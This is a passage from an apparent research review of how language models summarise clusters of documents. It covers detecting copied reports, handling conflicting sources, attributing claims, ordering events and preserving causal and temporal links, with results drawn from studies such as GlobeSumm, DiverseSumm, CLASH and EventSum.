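A report with ten such items, of which two are new, has a novelty of 0.2. Anything below 0.4 counts as a copy. This threshold caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. On 15,084 real articles with inserted claims, the two checks together cut the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from around 60% to 9% for plain copies and 14% for rewrites. When the rewriter invented details to make the rewrites look independent, phi4 still accepted 34%.

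Journalists' own rewrites are harder to detect because they usually add new names and figures. The novelty check caught only 17% of reports that shared a source in this way. Missed copies most affect a system that simply counts sources. Even if it recognises 92% of copies, there is a 57% chance that it will count at least one out of ten copies as a separate source.

These experiments measured which claims a model accepted, so they don't show how much removing copies would improve a summary's coverage. Removing copies may not shorten the input much either. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *GLOBESUMM*, had annotators compare 50 pairs of news reports on the same events, drawn from a collection in 26 languages. About 190 facts appeared in both reports of a pair, and 480 appeared in only one. Deleting the second mention of each repeated fact would remove roughly a fifth of all the mentions,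 though a cluster full of agency reprints would shrink far more.

Deleting copies may still be worthwhile for the space it saves. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which duplicates and paraphrases barely improved the correctness of answers, while more varied documents improved it a lot. But a summariser should record how many outlets carried each story before deleting copies, since that number helps identify which facts are central.

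## What happens when the documents disagree?

When documents disagree, language models usually give one version and leave out the others. In small tests, asking a model to report disagreements helps a great deal. But the model still has to find them, and that gets harder as the number of documents grows.

### Kinds of disagreement

Documents disagree for different reasons, and a good summary treats each kind differently.

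| Kind | Example | What the summary should do |
|---|---|---|
| Update | A storm's death toll rises as rescuers search | Give the latest figure and its date |
| Different counting rules | One toll includes missing people, another only bodies found | State what each figure counts |
| Error | A report puts Hurricane Otis at 5 on the Richter scale, which measures earthquakes | Correct the error or leave it out |
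| Different judgements | Some accounts call the Soviet takeover of Bessarabia in 1940 an occupation, others a liberation | Report both views and who holds them |

Some apparent conflicts disappear when the summary keeps the details. The Hebei flood's two death tolls, 9 and 29, conflict only if the summary drops their dates. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a Korean report puts a German grant to a sea rescue charity at about 1.14 billion won, while a Hungarian report puts it at 790,000 euros, which is roughly the same amount.

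GlobeSumm is Ye and colleagues' multilingual collection of reports on 370 news events. They sorted the conflicts in it into updates, differing perspectives, cultural discrepancies such as different currencies, errors within an article, and a catch-all category, with a rule for handling each. For an update, the summary should give only the new figure. For differing perspectives, it should present both neutrally. They conclude that how well the stronger models summarize depends a lot on how well they handle differing perspectives.

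The rules for handling different kinds of disagreement differ so much that mistaking one kind for another causes errors. Suppose the police count 12 dead after a train crash, and the next day a hospital reports eight, counting only the people who died there. A summariser that treats the hospital's figure as an update will report eight deaths.

Two medical trials of the same drug can also disagree by chance alone, and researchers usually average their results, giving larger trials more weight. Averaging makes no sense for rival accounts of a single event. If one source puts a battle's casualties at 15,000 and another at 1,500, an average misrepresents both, as Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) point out in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*.

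### Possible conflicts and actual ones

To check every document against every other, a summariser must compare

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, where n is the number of documents. Ten documents make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950, so ten times the documents means 110 times the comparisons.

But this only counts where conflicts could occur. The three annotators who looked for repeated facts in 50 pairs of GlobeSumm reports also each found between 39 and 45 conflicts, a little under one per pair. At that rate, ten reports would have 35 to 40 conflicts between pairs, but many of these would repeat the same dispute. If nine reports date an accident to Monday and one to Tuesday, nine pairs conflict over a single date.

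Conflicts are much rarer in workplace rules. *CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a system that looks for contradictions across policy documents. It counts two clauses as contradictory only if some situation falls under both and no single action can satisfy both. A leave policy for lecturers can't contradict a stricter one for temporary staff, because nobody is subject to both. The researchers ran the system on 27 volumes of American federal personnel policy and confirmed two contradictions among 2,449 clauses, which form almost 3 million possible pairs.

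The chance that at least one document disagrees about a given fact rises with the number of documents. If each document has a 5% chance of getting a fact wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 10% for two documents, 40% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Copied reports lower these figures because they tend to share the same errors.

### How many of the different answers reach the summary?

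News reports often answer the same question differently without contradicting each other. *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2023) measures how many of these answers models include in their summaries. Its dataset, DiverseSumm, has 245 news stories with ten articles each. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote questions about each story and extracted each article's answers, another program grouped answers with the same meaning, and people checked the results. The average story has about 2.5 questions, with 3.4 different answers to each.

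The researchers tuned their prompts to ask for this variety, and human raters judged the summaries. GPT-4 covered 36.6% of the answers, and 95.6% of its sentences were faithful to the articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo covered 35.7%, and 98.4% of its sentences were faithful. Each question had 3.4 answers on average, so GPT-4 included only about 1.25 of them. A summary that gave just one answer would cover about 29%.

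GPT-4's context window was 8,000 tokens at the time, so it received five sentences from each article, and some answers may have been missing from its input. GPT-3.5 Turbo received the full articles and did no better, though it was also a weaker model. Models that read whole articles covered common answers well, while those that read extracts did well on rare answers, which dissenting answers often are.

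Many of the omitted answers were compatible with those in the summary, so the 37% doesn't measure how often the summaries reported contradictions. All the clusters also had ten articles, so the study can't show whether summaries cover fewer of the different answers as clusters grow.

### Four ways a summary can mishandle a conflict

Suppose again that one source puts a battle's casualties at 15,000 and another at 1,500.

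| Failure | Sentence in the summary | Support in the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Picking one side silently | The battle caused 15,000 casualties. | One source |
| Blending incompatible claims | The battle caused about 8,000 casualties. | None |
| Inventing a consensus | Historians agree that the battle caused 15,000 casualties. | One source for the figure, none for the agreement |
| Giving a weak claim equal standing | Estimates range from 1,500 to 15,000. (Historians have discredited the higher figure.) | Both sources |

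A faithfulness check that looks for supporting passages should catch the blended figure, but it will accept the first and last sentences.

### Picking one side silently

Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, tested how models respond to a plain contradiction. They inserted statements into about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text that gave three different answers to a question, such as which city is the capital of Xaltruvia, an invented country. They varied where the answers appeared, in what order and how often, and then asked the models the question.

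Across eight open models and two small OpenAI models, 82.6% of replies gave a single answer, 14.2% mentioned more than one, and 3.1% declined to answer or expressed doubt. The share of single answers ranged from 64.6% for Qwen2.5 (32B) to 98.2% for Gemma 2 (9B).

The models' choice of answer had little to do with evidence. Repetition strongly affected it, as in the tests of copied reports, and some models favored certain made-up names over others. When Qwen2.5 (32B) did explain its choice, the explanation favored the most recent answer in one arrangement of the text and the most repeated answer in another.

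GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did much better. In a trial of 50 texts, they consistently noticed the contradiction and typically refused to choose. The researchers had a limited budget and did not test them further.

In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) ran a newer version with 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They placed two conflicting names in separate news articles, for example by naming two different people as the original singer of an invented band. Inputs ranged from about 1,000 to about 25,000 words, with up to 34 articles in the longest. The table shows how often two of the models gave both names, with and without an instruction to answer with only the full name.

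| Model | Instruction | 1,000 words | 25,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Name only | 0 of 2,400 | 13 of 2,400 |
| GPT-5.2 | No restriction | 1,113 of 3,000 | not reported |
| GPT-5 nano | Name only | 1 of 2,400 | 0 of 2,400 |
| GPT-5 nano | No restriction | 367 of 3,000 | 12 of 3,000 |

The name-only instruction leaves the model almost no room to mention a conflict, so the near-zero results are not surprising. Without that instruction, GPT-5.2 gave both names 37% of the time. That is still well below GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the earlier trial, perhaps because the conflicting statements in the earlier texts were sometimes in consecutive sentences.

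GPT-5 nano's rate of reporting a conflict between two articles fell from 12% to 0.4% as the researchers added other articles that did not bear on it. This is the most direct evidence that a larger input makes a model less likely to report a disagreement, but it comes from one small model. The researchers set all the reasoning models to their lowest level of effort, so the models might do better with more time to reason. A user who asks for a singer's name also expects one name, while a summary has more room to give both.

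Language also affects which version the model picks. Östling and Kurfalı swapped the languages of the two articles, changing nothing else. With the longest inputs, GPT-5.2 chose the name in the English article over the one in the Russian article both before and after the swap in 80 of 120 comparisons. It chose the name in the Russian article both times in six. The researchers write that factors other than language decided at least 90% of cases, but they seem to have divided the count for one pair of languages by the total for all ten pairs.

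In slides for a talk, Kurfalı (2026) calls the failure to mention a conflict "conflict blindness" and distinguishes it from hallucination, where the answer has no support in the documents. Some of the documents do support a conflict-blind answer, but it leaves out what the others say.

### Blending incompatible claims

There is less evidence on blending. Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) write in *LegalWiz* that models often merge contradictory legal sources into one unsound statement, but do not measure how often.

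The clearest examples come from biology, where the sources' claims were usually compatible but the model combined them wrongly. *LitSumm* (Green, Ribas and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to summarise research on more than 4,600 RNA molecules, with a citation for each claim. One source linked a protein called ETV5 to the level of an RNA, and another passage described an effect of DNA damage on a different molecule. GPT-4 combined them to suggest that ETV5 might control the RNA in response to DNA damage, which neither source supports.

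An automatic check caught that error but missed others. Four of the researchers rated 94% of a sample of 50 summaries good or excellent. Most of the inadequate ones had combined facts from several sources badly or cited the wrong source. The checker, which was also GPT-4, tended to miss false inferences because the sources indirectly supported them.

Blending can also happen when a summary leaves out the conditions on each claim. Papers on different species often use the same name for an RNA, so a summary can credit the human version with a function that researchers observed in another animal. To avoid this, Green and colleagues mostly searched for names that specify the species. They acknowledge that this left out relevant papers that use the general name.

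### Inventing a consensus

Creanga and colleagues tested summaries of the Night Attack at Târgoviște, in which Vlad the Impaler, the ruler of Wallachia in present-day Romania, raided the Ottoman army in 1462. They extracted claims from the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles, had a language model match conflicting claims, and asked for a summary. A separate instance of the model scored the summary from 0 to 1.

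When the model was told only to "Summarize these sources", its summaries scored 0.47 for neutrality and 0.60 for preserving the conflict. The model often adopted one side's account, for example on whether the attack had succeeded. Creanga and colleagues call this a hallucinated consensus, although in some cases the model may just be picking a side. Their scores do not distinguish a summary that leaves out the Turkish account from one that claims both sides agree.

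A one-sided set of documents can also create a false consensus before any model reads it. Creanga and colleagues examined 119 citations in the Romanian, Hungarian and English Wikipedia articles on the Battle of Posada, fought between Wallachia and Hungary in 1330. Only two sources appeared in more than one language edition. In the Romanian article, 91% of the citations supported the Romanian account, while the Hungarian article cited the two sides about equally. A model that read only the sources cited in the Romanian article would find near agreement, and adding more sources like them would make that agreement look stronger.

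### Giving a weak claim equal standing

A summary can report every side and still mislead readers about how strong each side is. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) tested whether summaries reflect the balance of their sources. They used film reviews, about 27 per film, and medical reviews from the Cochrane Collaboration, with about seven trials each.

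The film test used a trained classifier to measure how positive each summary was, then compared the result with the percentage of critics who liked the film. Scores are R², the share of the variation in the critics' verdicts that the summaries' tone accounts for. Human summaries scored 0.697, the best of the models trained for the task scored 0.611, and GPT-4 scored 0.808. GPT-4's summaries were about four times as long as the human ones, which may have made their tone easier to measure. Although their tone matched the critics' verdicts best, GPT-4's summaries had the third lowest score of 15 systems on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

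DeYoung and colleagues found that even the best models' summaries changed too much when the reviews were reordered and too little when the mix of positive and negative reviews changed. A summary of nine good reviews and one bad one may therefore read too much like a summary of five of each, making the criticism seem more widely shared than it is.

The medical results are much harder to interpret. The researchers used a program called RobotReviewer to judge whether each summary reported a significant effect, and compared that with the pooled result of the trials. Even for the human-written summaries, its verdict matched the pooled result only 68.6% of the time. Only about a third of the reviews reported a significant effect, so a program that always answered "no significant effect" would have done almost as well. PlanSum, an older summariser, scored 68.3%, and its F1 was about what that program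 would get. This test can't show whether models weigh medical evidence properly.

DeYoung and colleagues propose having a model write several different summaries and choosing the one that best matches the expected balance. If none comes close, the system gives no summary. The extra summaries take more computation, and the method needs a reliable way to measure balance, which the researchers had for films but not for trials.

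### Prompts that ask for disagreement

In the Night Attack experiment, changing the prompt almost eliminated the problem.

| Instruction | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the conflict, say which source claims what, and do not resolve it | 1.00 | 1.00 |

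The instructions in the last prompt almost exactly matched what the judge rewarded, so its perfect score means little. The other two prompts are better evidence because they scored nearly as well without an instruction to preserve the conflict. But the test covered only one event, and the model received a list of claims with the conflicts already matched.

Asking a model to report disagreements works less well when it must find them itself. When prompted for variety, GPT-4 covered only 37% of the answers in DiverseSumm. Östling and Kurfalı cite research in which leading models found about 60% of planted contradictions when told to look for them. Tests that tell the model to look for conflicts overestimate how many it would report in an ordinary summary.

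Telling a model never to resolve disputes can also give a weak claim the same standing as a well-supported one. For Hurricane Otis, the summary would keep the Richter scale as one side of a debate. Creanga and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend combining the prompt with fact-checking. It would be better to tell the model to correct clear errors, use the latest figure when a report updates an earlier one, and preserve only the disputes that remain. To do this, the model must be able to distinguish between these kinds of disagreement.

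### Attributing claims to sources

Attribution lets a summary report two incompatible claims without endorsing either, and lets the reader check them. Green and colleagues produced attributed summaries for about five cents and in 29 seconds each, including automatic checks and revisions. Their check of the claims against the sources found problems in 17.3% of summaries, and revision fixed about half of those.

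The larger problem is space. The average DiverseSumm story has about 2.5 questions but 8.5 answers, so a summary that attributes every answer needs more than three times as many points as one that gives a single answer to each question. A summary of fixed length would have to leave out other facts to make room.

The citation scores on SummHay showed that attribution is also least reliable in large clusters, where readers need it most. A wrong attribution may do more harm in a dispute than elsewhere, because it can credit a claim to the side that denies it.

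### Finding the conflicts first

The remaining option is to search for conflicts before writing the summary. Ye and colleagues did this when they made the summaries for GlobeSumm. They gave GPT-4 their definitions of each kind of conflict and had it list the conflicts between documents, propose a resolution for each, and then write the summary. On the 50 pairs of reports, GPT-4 found nearly twice as many conflicts as the human annotators. People checked 93 of its proposed resolutions and judged 90 correct.

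People often miss contradictions too. In the test by Mantravadi and colleagues, reviewers noticed contradictions planted in invented legal documents in only 43% of cases. When annotators judged pairs of statements that a program had picked out, they agreed with one another about 95% of the time. Judging a possible conflict therefore seems much easier than finding one in a long text.

CLASH separates these two tasks. On 100 human resources documents from a local government, it worked as follows:

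1. A model added a sentence to each of the 1,755 clauses to explain what it covers and whom it applies to.
2. For each clause, the system picked the 25 most promising matches. It looked for clauses similar either to the original or to an invented clause that would contradict it. This cut more than 1.5 million possible pairs to about 31,000.
3. GPT-5 mini rejected the pairs that did not plausibly conflict, which left 490.
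4. A second model, usually a stronger one, read each remaining pair together with the five clauses before and after each half, and decided whether they really conflicted.

The researchers planted 100 contradictions in the documents. With GPT-5.1 in the last step, the system found 76 and raised five false alarms. When it wasn't given the surrounding clauses, it found 81 but raised 29 false alarms, often because the next clause made an exception.

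Sami and colleagues also gave other models one whole document at a time and asked for every contradiction within it. The models found more than 90% of the contradictions, but fewer than 14% of those they reported were real. A reader would have to check more than seven reported contradictions, on average, to find a real one.

CLASH was weaker on contradictions between documents, the kind that matters most for a cluster. In the local government collection, it found 82% to 94% of contradictions within a document, depending on the model, but only 55% to 59% of those between documents. The gap was smaller on a university's regulations, where it also found three real contradictions that the researchers had not planted. One was between two policies that required different forms for the same discrimination report.

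The system compares each clause with at most 25 others, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of clauses rather than to its square. GPT-5.1 completed the final step for the 490 pairs in only 73 seconds, with ten requests running at once, but GPT-5 mini first had to screen the other 31,000.

Sami and colleagues did not use the results to write summaries. News may also be harder, because two policy clauses about the same form tend to use similar words, while two reporters may describe the same event quite differently. If the search does not pair their accounts, the conflict does not reach the last step.

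## Are temporal and causal links lost first?

The evidence so far does not support a general rule that summaries lose the links between events before the events themselves, though there is a good argument that they should. In the most direct test, models kept causal and temporal links best with a moderate number of documents, while almost every other measure fell as documents were added. However, irrelevant text did more damage to causal links than to events in several models.

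### Why links should be fragile

A summary keeps a link only if it includes both events and says how they are connected. Suppose it includes each event with probability r, independently of the other, and states the connection with probability q when both events are present. The link then survives with probability

$$r \times r \times q = r^2 q$$

The share of links kept is 0.64q when r = 0.8 and 0.25q when r = 0.5. So when the share of events kept falls from 80% to 50%, the share of links kept falls by about three fifths, even if the model is as good as before at stating links. A chain of three events has two links and survives with probability r³q², which is at most 12.5% when r = 0.5.

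Assuming that events are kept or dropped independently probably underestimates how many links survive. A writer who reports the deaths in a flood will nearly always report the flood. If the writer always keeps or drops two linked events together, the link survives with probability rq, which at r = 0.5 is twice as high as under independence. Linked events also tend to be central to the story, so r should be higher for them than for the average event.

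The two events may also be in different documents, like the typhoon and the deaths in the Hebei reports. The model then has to infer the connection, which should lower q. But extra documents can raise q, because one of them may state the connection outright. If each report has a 10% chance of doing so, independently of the others, at least one does in 41% of clusters of five, 65% of clusters of ten and 88% of clusters of twenty. More documents tend to lower r but can raise q, so we can't tell from this argument even which direction the effect goes.

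### How EventSum measures links

EventSum, the collection that includes the Hebei floods, has 5 to 20 Chinese news reports for each event. For the 585 events in the test set, annotators wrote new summaries and marked the sentences describing key events, the causal links between those sentences, and details such as times, places and people. An average test case has about four event sentences, two causal links and eight details. A language model labelled the temporal links, marking only pairs of events that were next to each other in time and had a clear order.

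Zhu and colleagues calculate recall separately for each of the four types of item:

$$\text{Recall}_k = \frac{\sum_{e \in E_k} \Gamma(e, s)}{|E_k|}$$

Here E_k is the set of expected items of type k, and s is the model's summary. Γ(e, s) is 1 if item e follows from the summary and 0 otherwise. If one of four expected event sentences follows from the summary, its event recall is 25%.

A separate entailment model makes the decision for each type. Zhu and colleagues trained these models on pairs of a text and a statement that the text supports, plus pairs where it does not. They made the unsupported pairs in three ways:

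- They deleted the sentences in the text that were most similar to the statement.
- They changed the statement, for example by altering a date, place or number, or by adding or removing details.
- They replaced the text with a similar one about something else.

The entailment models scored between 92 and 97 on held-out examples. They also agreed with human judgements in 91% to 97% of cases on a sample of 50 summaries by Claude 3 Opus.

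The table shows seven of the ten models tested.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | Event sentences | Details | Causal links | Temporal links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 45.1 | 25.7 | 50.3 | 67.3 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 47.2 | 27.4 | 48.4 | 66.7 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 47.5 | 21.7 | 46.2 | 56.1 | 40.0 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 47.9 | 24.5 | 44.2 | 55.2 | 40.5 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 35.7 | 14.8 | 31.4 | 50.3 | 39.6 |
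| GLM-4 9B, million-token window | 49.3 | 23.9 | 43.8 | 47.5 | 31.8 |
| GLM-4 9B, 128,000-token window | 48.2 | 16.2 | 32.8 | 22.8 | 15.3 |

All ten models scored higher on causal links than on event sentences, and nine also scored higher on temporal links. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that summaries preserve links much better than events.

### Why the levels are not comparable

Claude 3 Opus kept 67.3% of the causal links but only 25.7% of the event sentences, or roughly 745 links and 600 event sentences across the test set. Each link needs two events, so these figures are consistent only if the kept events were very densely linked, which is unlikely when an average case has four events and two links.

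The event measure must therefore be stricter than the link measure. An event sentence often contains a date, a place and a number, and the entailment model learned from its training pairs to reject a statement if one such detail was wrong. But a summary may get credit for a link when it conveys only the gist of the two events. The human judges found the same gap on their sample, with 24.2% of event sentences and 71.7% of causal links present, so the gap isn't just an error by the entailment models.

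The link measures may also count some lost links as preserved. None of the three kinds of unsupported pair in the training data keeps both events and removes or reverses only the connection, so an entailment model could do well on that data by checking only whether both events are present. It might then accept a summary saying that the bridge collapsed "and" floodwater had washed away its foundations, even though the summary no longer states the causal link. The human check gives some reassurance, but it covered only one model's summaries.

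Zhu and colleagues also told the models to write in chronological order and to include temporal and causal relations. Models given an ordinary request for a summary might preserve fewer of these links.

Comparing models on the same measure is safer than comparing measures. The two versions of GLM-4 are almost equal on ROUGE-1, but the million-token version kept twice as many links of both kinds. This is roughly what the r² calculation predicts, since its event recall was 48% higher. Yi-1.5 doesn't fit the calculation, because it kept half of the causal links despite having the lowest event recall of the ten models.

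Zhu and colleagues take the difference between the GLM-4 versions as evidence that a longer context window helps. The average cluster has only about 13,500 characters, though, so it fits easily in either window. Differences in training seem a more likely explanation.

### What happened as documents were added

When Zhu and colleagues grouped their results by the number of documents, almost all the measures fell as the number rose. Causal and temporal recall, however, were highest at a medium number of documents and fell only in larger clusters.

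Link recall started to fall later than event recall, whereas it should have started earlier if links were lost first. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models capture relations between events better within a certain range of document numbers, until the material becomes too complex. Alternatively, the first few extra reports may state connections that the others leave out, so that q rises faster than r falls.

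However, the result is weak evidence in either direction. Each group contains different events, and clusters with more documents tend to be longer and may cover more time. No cluster has more than 20 documents, so the test can't show what happens at 100. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier.

The temporal labels are also less reliable than the causal ones. In a sample that Zhu and colleagues checked, 83% of cases had at least 80% of their main temporal links labelled correctly. The labels seem to come from the original encyclopedia entries rather than the summaries the annotators wrote for the test set.

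### Evidence that links are more fragile

Zhu and colleagues also put worked examples in the prompt, each with a cluster of reports and its summary. The examples were about other events, so their reports acted as distractors. The table shows the scores with zero and three examples for the four models that could handle the longer input.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | Event sentences | Causal links | Temporal links |
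|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 47.2 → 42.6 | 27.4 → 21.8 | 66.7 → 37.5 | 53.5 → 31.9 |
| GLM-4 9B, million-token window | 49.3 → 47.6 | 23.9 → 22.1 | 47.5 → 38.7 | 31.8 → 28.2 |
| GLM-4 9B, 128,000-token window | 48.2 → 47.7 | 16.2 → 16.1 | 22.8 → 15.8 | 15.3 → 16.2 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 47.9 → 47.1 | 24.5 → 26.4 | 55.2 → 52.6 | 40.5 → 40.4 |

Relative drops are more useful here than absolute scores because they compare each measure with its own starting value. Qwen2 lost 10% of its ROUGE-1 score and 20% of its event recall, but 44% of its causal recall and 40% of its temporal recall. By the r² calculation, the drop in event recall alone would cause a 37% loss of links, so most of the lost links could be due to missing events rather than missing connections between the events that remained.

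Qwen2's context window holds 32,000 tokens. Three examples and the cluster would average about 54,000 characters, which may well have been too long. If part of the input was cut off, some of the reports never reached the model. Truncation can't explain why GLM-4, which has a million-token window, lost 19% of its causal recall, 11% of its temporal recall and 8% of its event recall.

Causal recall fell in all four models, though only slightly in InternLM2.5, whose event recall rose. Temporal recall fell clearly in only two. So causal links seem more easily lost than events when the input contains irrelevant text, but the evidence for temporal links is weaker. Zhu and colleagues point out that the examples may also have changed the style of the summaries.

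Results for longer-running events also suggest that word overlap hides losses. Nearly 40% of the events in EventSum lasted more than a day, and 13% lasted more than a month. All the scores fell as the time span grew, but the four recall measures fell more than ROUGE and BERTScore. This larger drop affected recall of events and details as well as links. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because a longer event has more to fit into a short summary.

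### Putting events in order

A summary can include every event and still leave readers unsure what happened when. A summary of one article can follow that article's order, but the articles in a cluster may each present events in a different order. To test how much ordering matters, Barzilay, Elhadad and McKeown (2002), in *Inferring Strategies for Sentence Ordering in Multidocument News Summarization*, took ten automatic summaries that judges had marked down for poor ordering and rearranged the sentences by hand, without changing the content.

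| Reader's rating | Original order | Rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| Incomprehensible | 7 | 3 |
| Somewhat comprehensible | 2 | 2 |
| Comprehensible | 1 | 5 |

With only ten summaries and one reader for each version, the improvement falls just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.07). In interviews, readers of badly ordered summaries tended to blame the choice of content, even when the content was fine. Some complaints about missing information may therefore be caused by poor ordering.

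Barzilay and colleagues then compared two automatic methods. Majority ordering puts statement A before statement B if most of the articles that contain both do so. This can produce a contradiction, because one article may put A before B, another B before C, and a third C before A. The method then searches for the order that agrees with as many articles as possible. Chronological ordering sorts statements by the publication time of the first article to report each one.

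| Method | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority ordering | 3 | 14 | 8 |
| Chronological ordering | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Majority ordering worked well when the articles had similar structures and badly when they did not. Barzilay and colleagues gave it up because they expected less agreement in large clusters. Their news service typically grouped seven articles, but some clusters had up to 70. Their concern was reasonable, but they did not test whether the method got worse with more articles. It also produced far fewer poor summaries than the method they kept.

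Wrong dates were not the main problem with chronological ordering. When the researchers restored the true order of events by hand, the ratings did not visibly improve. The trouble was that quotations and background facts have no natural place in a sequence of events, and that sorting by time made the summaries jump between topics. The researchers therefore added a step that groups related statements:

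1. Divide each article into sections by topic.
2. Treat two statements as related if, in more than 60% of the cases where they appear in the same article, they are also in the same section.
3. Sort the groups by the earliest report in each, then sort the statements within each group in the same way.

This produced significantly better orderings than either of the simpler methods.

The sentences in a summary rarely have one correct order. When 50 people each arranged the same eight sentences, they produced 21 different orders, out of 40,320 possible. A score that compares a summary's order with a single reference would therefore penalise many good summaries.

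These systems assembled summaries from separately chosen sentences. Today's language models write continuous text and probably have less trouble with abrupt jumps, but they still have to work out when each event happened.

### When the publication date replaces the event date

News articles often omit an event's date, so summarisers commonly use the publication date instead. Chronological ordering does this for every statement. *Who's important?* (2025) presents a much newer method in which a language model extracts dated events from each article, and the prompt allows it to use the publication date when it is uncertain.

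Sorting events by publication date works for breaking news, which reporters publish within hours, but fails for background that emerges later. Suppose a bridge collapses on Tuesday, and on Thursday a newspaper reveals that inspectors had found cracks in March. Sorting puts the cracks after the collapse, so the summary reverses cause and effect. Adding a document fixes this only if it gives the date inspectors found the cracks or reported them before the collapse.

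### Do dates go before other content?

A timeline summary is a list of dates, each with a short account of what happened. Researchers score it for word overlap and for Date F1, which measures how well its dates match those of a reference timeline. Date F1 does not measure whether the summary connects the events on those dates.

Zhang, Li and Dou (2026), in *TimelineReasoner*, built a system that drafts a timeline from web pages, looks for gaps and searches again to fill them. They varied how many pages each follow-up search returned. The scores below are out of 100.

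| Pages per search | ROUGE-1, whole timeline | ROUGE-1, matching dates only | Date F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.6 | 9.3 | 33.5 |
| 20 | 36.3 | 11.3 | 37.6 |
| 30 | 33.6 | 9.5 | 35.3 |
| 40 | 31.3 | 8.6 | 35.1 |

All three scores peaked at 20 pages. From 20 pages to 40, Date F1 fell by 7% and ROUGE-1 for the whole timeline fell by 14%, so dates declined less than the rest of the content. Zhang and colleagues think the extra pages add noise and conflicting reports. Scores for links in EventSum peaked in a similar way, but here the scores for other content peaked too.

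The choice of method had a much larger effect on dates. When the same language model wrote the timeline in a single pass, its Date F1 was 18.2, less than half the full system's 37.7. Its ROUGE-1 was 26.8, about three quarters of the full system's 36.3. Dates can therefore suffer more than wording when a model works in a single pass, even if they aren't lost first as the number of pages grows.

Finding the dates may be the easier part of building a timeline. *TIM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of timelines for more than 1,000 news topics. It reports that general-purpose models can locate dates but have trouble judging which news belongs to a topic and how the topic develops.

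### Can a model recover causes if it looks for them?

*NTS-CoT* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to reduce omissions from timelines by making a model look for causes. In an early check, volunteers read 300 summaries of what happened on a given date and found that 23.7% left out information. In the method, the model drafts a summary from the reports about an event, lists causal links between the reports, and uses them to revise the draft. In one case, the draft said that a man named Saleh had arrived in the United States, and the revision added that he had come for medical treatment.

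Removing the causal step lowered ROUGE-1 by only 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 100 on the three collections tested, and did not change Date F1. This could mean that the step rarely adds anything useful, or that ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, doesn't capture its value. The step added only three words to the Saleh summary, which would barely change the score even if they mattered a great deal to the reader. Lyu and colleagues say the step adds little new content because the reports it works from are already short and overlap, but they take the small drops as a sign that it helps.

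Human judgments also provide little support for the causal step. Judges compared the full method with an earlier system on 217 dates. They preferred the full method for completeness 54% of the time, which could easily be chance, and for faithfulness 68% of the time. The two systems differ in several ways, so neither result can be attributed to the causal step alone.

Lyu and colleagues report that performance was stable for clusters of up to 200 news summaries, and they credit the causal step. However, the method splits large clusters into smaller batches, so the model never handles 200 summaries at once. Also, if the scores hardly change without the causal step, we can't use those scores to tell whether causal links survive in large clusters.

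Lei and Huang (2025), in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, identified the links between events before the model started writing. They used sets of three American political articles, one each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Their system marks the events in each article and the relations between them, including order and cause. It then identifies events that appear in more than one article and gives the summariser the full network of events and relations.

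Matching events in this way can join links from different documents. Once the system matches the rain in two of the Hebei reports, it has a chain from the typhoon to the deaths.

Llama 2 (7B)'s ROUGE-2 score rose from 19.3 to 21.3 with the relations within articles, and to 22.3 with the full network, which also included matched events and moral judgements about them. Human ratings of how well the summaries recovered the articles' content rose from 74 to 87 out of 100. GPT-4 scored 97 on the same rating without the network, so stronger models may have less to gain.

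These results suggest that the smaller model was missing useful connections, but they do not show that causal links were responsible, because the relations within articles also included the order of events, repeated mentions of an event, and events that form part of larger ones. Lei and Huang say that their system finds most relations the text signals openly but can miss those it only implies. Implied links are also the ones a summariser is most likely to miss on its own.

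### Combining two accounts of one event

Summaries can lose details about a single event even when no links between events are involved. *Cross-Document Event-Keyed Summarization* (Walden, Kuchmiichuk and colleagues, 2024) presents SEAMuS, a collection of 1,265 short Wikipedia passages, each paired with an article it cites. For each pair, experts wrote one summary of a particular event from the passage alone and another from both texts. Most of the summaries are about one sentence long.

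The table shows how closely GPT-4o's summaries matched the experts' after the model had seen three examples. The details score compares the people, places and other elements of the event in the two summaries.

| Measure | Passage only | Both texts |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 72.5 | 61.2 |
| Details (F1) | 69.6 | 42.7 |
| Facts supported by the input | 81.6 | 88.5 |

With the second text, the score for details fell by 39% and word overlap by 16%, while the share of supported facts rose. The prompt listed the details for both texts, so the model had not failed to find them. It had to decide which to use and how to word them.

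The drop in score probably exaggerates the harm. The experts' summaries of both texts contain about one more detail each, and the score counts a detail only if the wording matches exactly. In a separate check of summaries based on both texts, human raters most often gave each model 4 or more out of 5. SEAMuS uses at most two documents, and each of its summaries describes a single event, so it can't show whether causal and temporal links are lost before other content.

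### Training on questions about dates

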